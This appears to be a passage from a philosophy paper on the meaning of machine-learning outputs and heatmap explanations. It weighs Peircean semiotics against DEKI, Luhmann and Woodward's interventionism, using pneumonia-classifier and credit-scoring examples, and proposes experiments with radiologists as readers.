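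They choose between such versions by a further principle, adapted from Timothy Williamson, that the right theory of content is the one that maximizes the knowledge *interpreters* gain from the system. Suppose SmartCredit often makes extreme errors about people who speculate in bitcoin. How much these errors affect its training depends on the scoring function. If a borrower is high risk and the program lowers its probability for "high risk" from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty rises only from 1.960 to 1.996 under the Brier score, but from 2 to 3 under a logarithmic score. On one theory, the output might then mean "high risk", and on another, "bitcoin speculator, or high risk for some other reason". Which theory gives the bank more knowledge depends on how many speculators apply and whether the bank would lend to them anyway.

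Although no individual's reading determines what a score is about, facts about the score's users help decide which theory of content is correct. This creates a difficulty for the X-ray case. A hospital statistician who has discovered the shortcut would learn more by taking a high score to mean "portable X-ray" than "pneumonia". If the principle followed users' knowledge that closely, the classifier would no longer be making mistakes. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the principle selects a general theory, not a meaning for each output, but the bank's lending policy would then be a rather local fact to rely on.

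A thought experiment separates their question from the one that heatmaps address. At one hospital, every training patient with pneumonia had a portable X-ray and no other patient did. One team trains a network on the label "pneumonia", and another trains an identical network, from the same starting point, on the label "portable". The labels coincide on every image, so the two networks end up with the same weights and produce the same scores and heatmaps. Yet a high score for a healthy patient with a portable X-ray is an error in the first network and correct in the second. The heatmap is a sign of what raised the score, while the training history determines what the score means.

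Lucie also asks which facts about her led to her score of 550. The theory of anchoring doesn't explain this, and Cappelen and Dever leave the contents of a system's internal states until after they have dealt with its outputs. They also think that much interpretability research looks for content in the wrong place, because it studies the computation instead of the system's surroundings. That may be right about what a score means, but the patient's doctors can know what it means and still not know why it is high. Semiotics lacks a comparable account of how training fixes the object of an output, though Peirce's claim that a symbol depends on convention is a start. The two theories conflict only if a semiotician holds that an output is about whatever its readers take it to be about, and Peirce's distinction between the immediate and the dynamic object rules that out.

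### The charge that semiotics only redescribes

A critic could accept all of this and conclude that semiotics is unnecessary. The table compares Peirce's terms with those of the two theories closest to his.

| Peirce | DEKI | Luhmann |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic object | Target | No counterpart outside the observing system |
| Sign vehicle | The thing that serves as the model | Utterance |
| Ground | Exemplified properties, together with the key | Selection of information |
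| Immediate object | Imputed properties | Information |
| Interpretant | No counterpart | Understanding |
| Index | No counterpart | No counterpart |

Gaps in some theories of explanation are not a reason to adopt semiotics, because other theories fill them. Páez offers an account of the reader's understanding, along with experiments. Woodward's theory covers the index, since a saliency map has the right connection with a classifier if intervening on the classifier would change the map in the appropriate way. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this connection by randomizing the classifier's weights, and they didn't need a theory of signs to do it.

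Having a single vocabulary for all these matters is a weak defence of semiotic accounts, although defenders sometimes call it an achievement in itself. Kitcher, who held that explanation consists in unifying phenomena, required a unifying theory to derive many results from a few patterns of argument. Nobody has derived the tests of heatmaps or the limits on mappings from Peirce's definitions; people applied the definitions to them afterwards.

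A more promising reply is that the rival theories contradict one another, so semiotics can't be repeating all of them. The patient's score of 0.4 could be explained by deducing it from a complete list of pixel values and weights, or by the remark about her cloudy lung. Erasmus and colleagues would accept the first as an explanation, though not an understandable one, and Esposito would have to accept the second. Semiotics rejects both, so its position differs from either of theirs. The list produces no useful interpretant in any human reader, and the remark misrepresents its object.

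This reply shows that the semiotic account differs from each rival. It doesn't show that the account is needed, because a theory that combined Woodward's interventions with DEKI's keys and a test of readers would also rule out the list and the remark. To answer the charge fully, defenders would need a case in which the semiotic account leads to a better result than this combination.

Semiotic accounts and Woodward's account would reach the same conclusion about longer chains of signs, such as the one from a classifier to the manager who buys the software. A semiotic analysis predicts that the connection with the network breaks at the step where someone names a feature. A follower of Woodward would find the same break by retraining the network and checking what changes at each link. The chain is therefore a good illustration, but it can't show which account is better.

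An experiment with readers could decide more. Suppose four groups of radiologists see the same heatmap with the same colour key, and three of the groups also get one extra sentence:

- The semiotic sentence names the object and the ground: "This map shows where the program's score came from, not where the disease is or why a region mattered."
- The contrastive sentence names the alternative: "This map shows why the score is higher than for an average X-ray."
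- The interventionist sentence describes a change: "Without the region in the corner, the probability would have been 35%."

All four groups then predict the classifier's probabilities for altered X-rays, including images of healthy lungs with a marker pasted on, and say what they would do about the patient. If the semiotic account is right that readers mostly go wrong by mistaking the object, the first sentence should reduce errors most on both the predictions and the treatment question. If the third sentence reduces errors equally on both, designers could get the same benefit from Woodward's theory without the vocabulary of signs. The treatment question is the fairer test because the third sentence includes an example prediction, which gives it an advantage on the prediction task.

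A second experiment would test whether the vocabulary helps designers foresee mistakes. Two groups of developers would receive the same faulty explanation and list the ways readers might misunderstand it. One group would use Peirce's terms, and the other would use DEKI's four conditions and a reminder to think about the reader. The organisers would then show the explanation to radiologists and count how many of the radiologists' mistakes each group had predicted. Without the reminder, the comparison would be unfair, since the semiotic group might predict more mistakes only because it had thought about readers at all.
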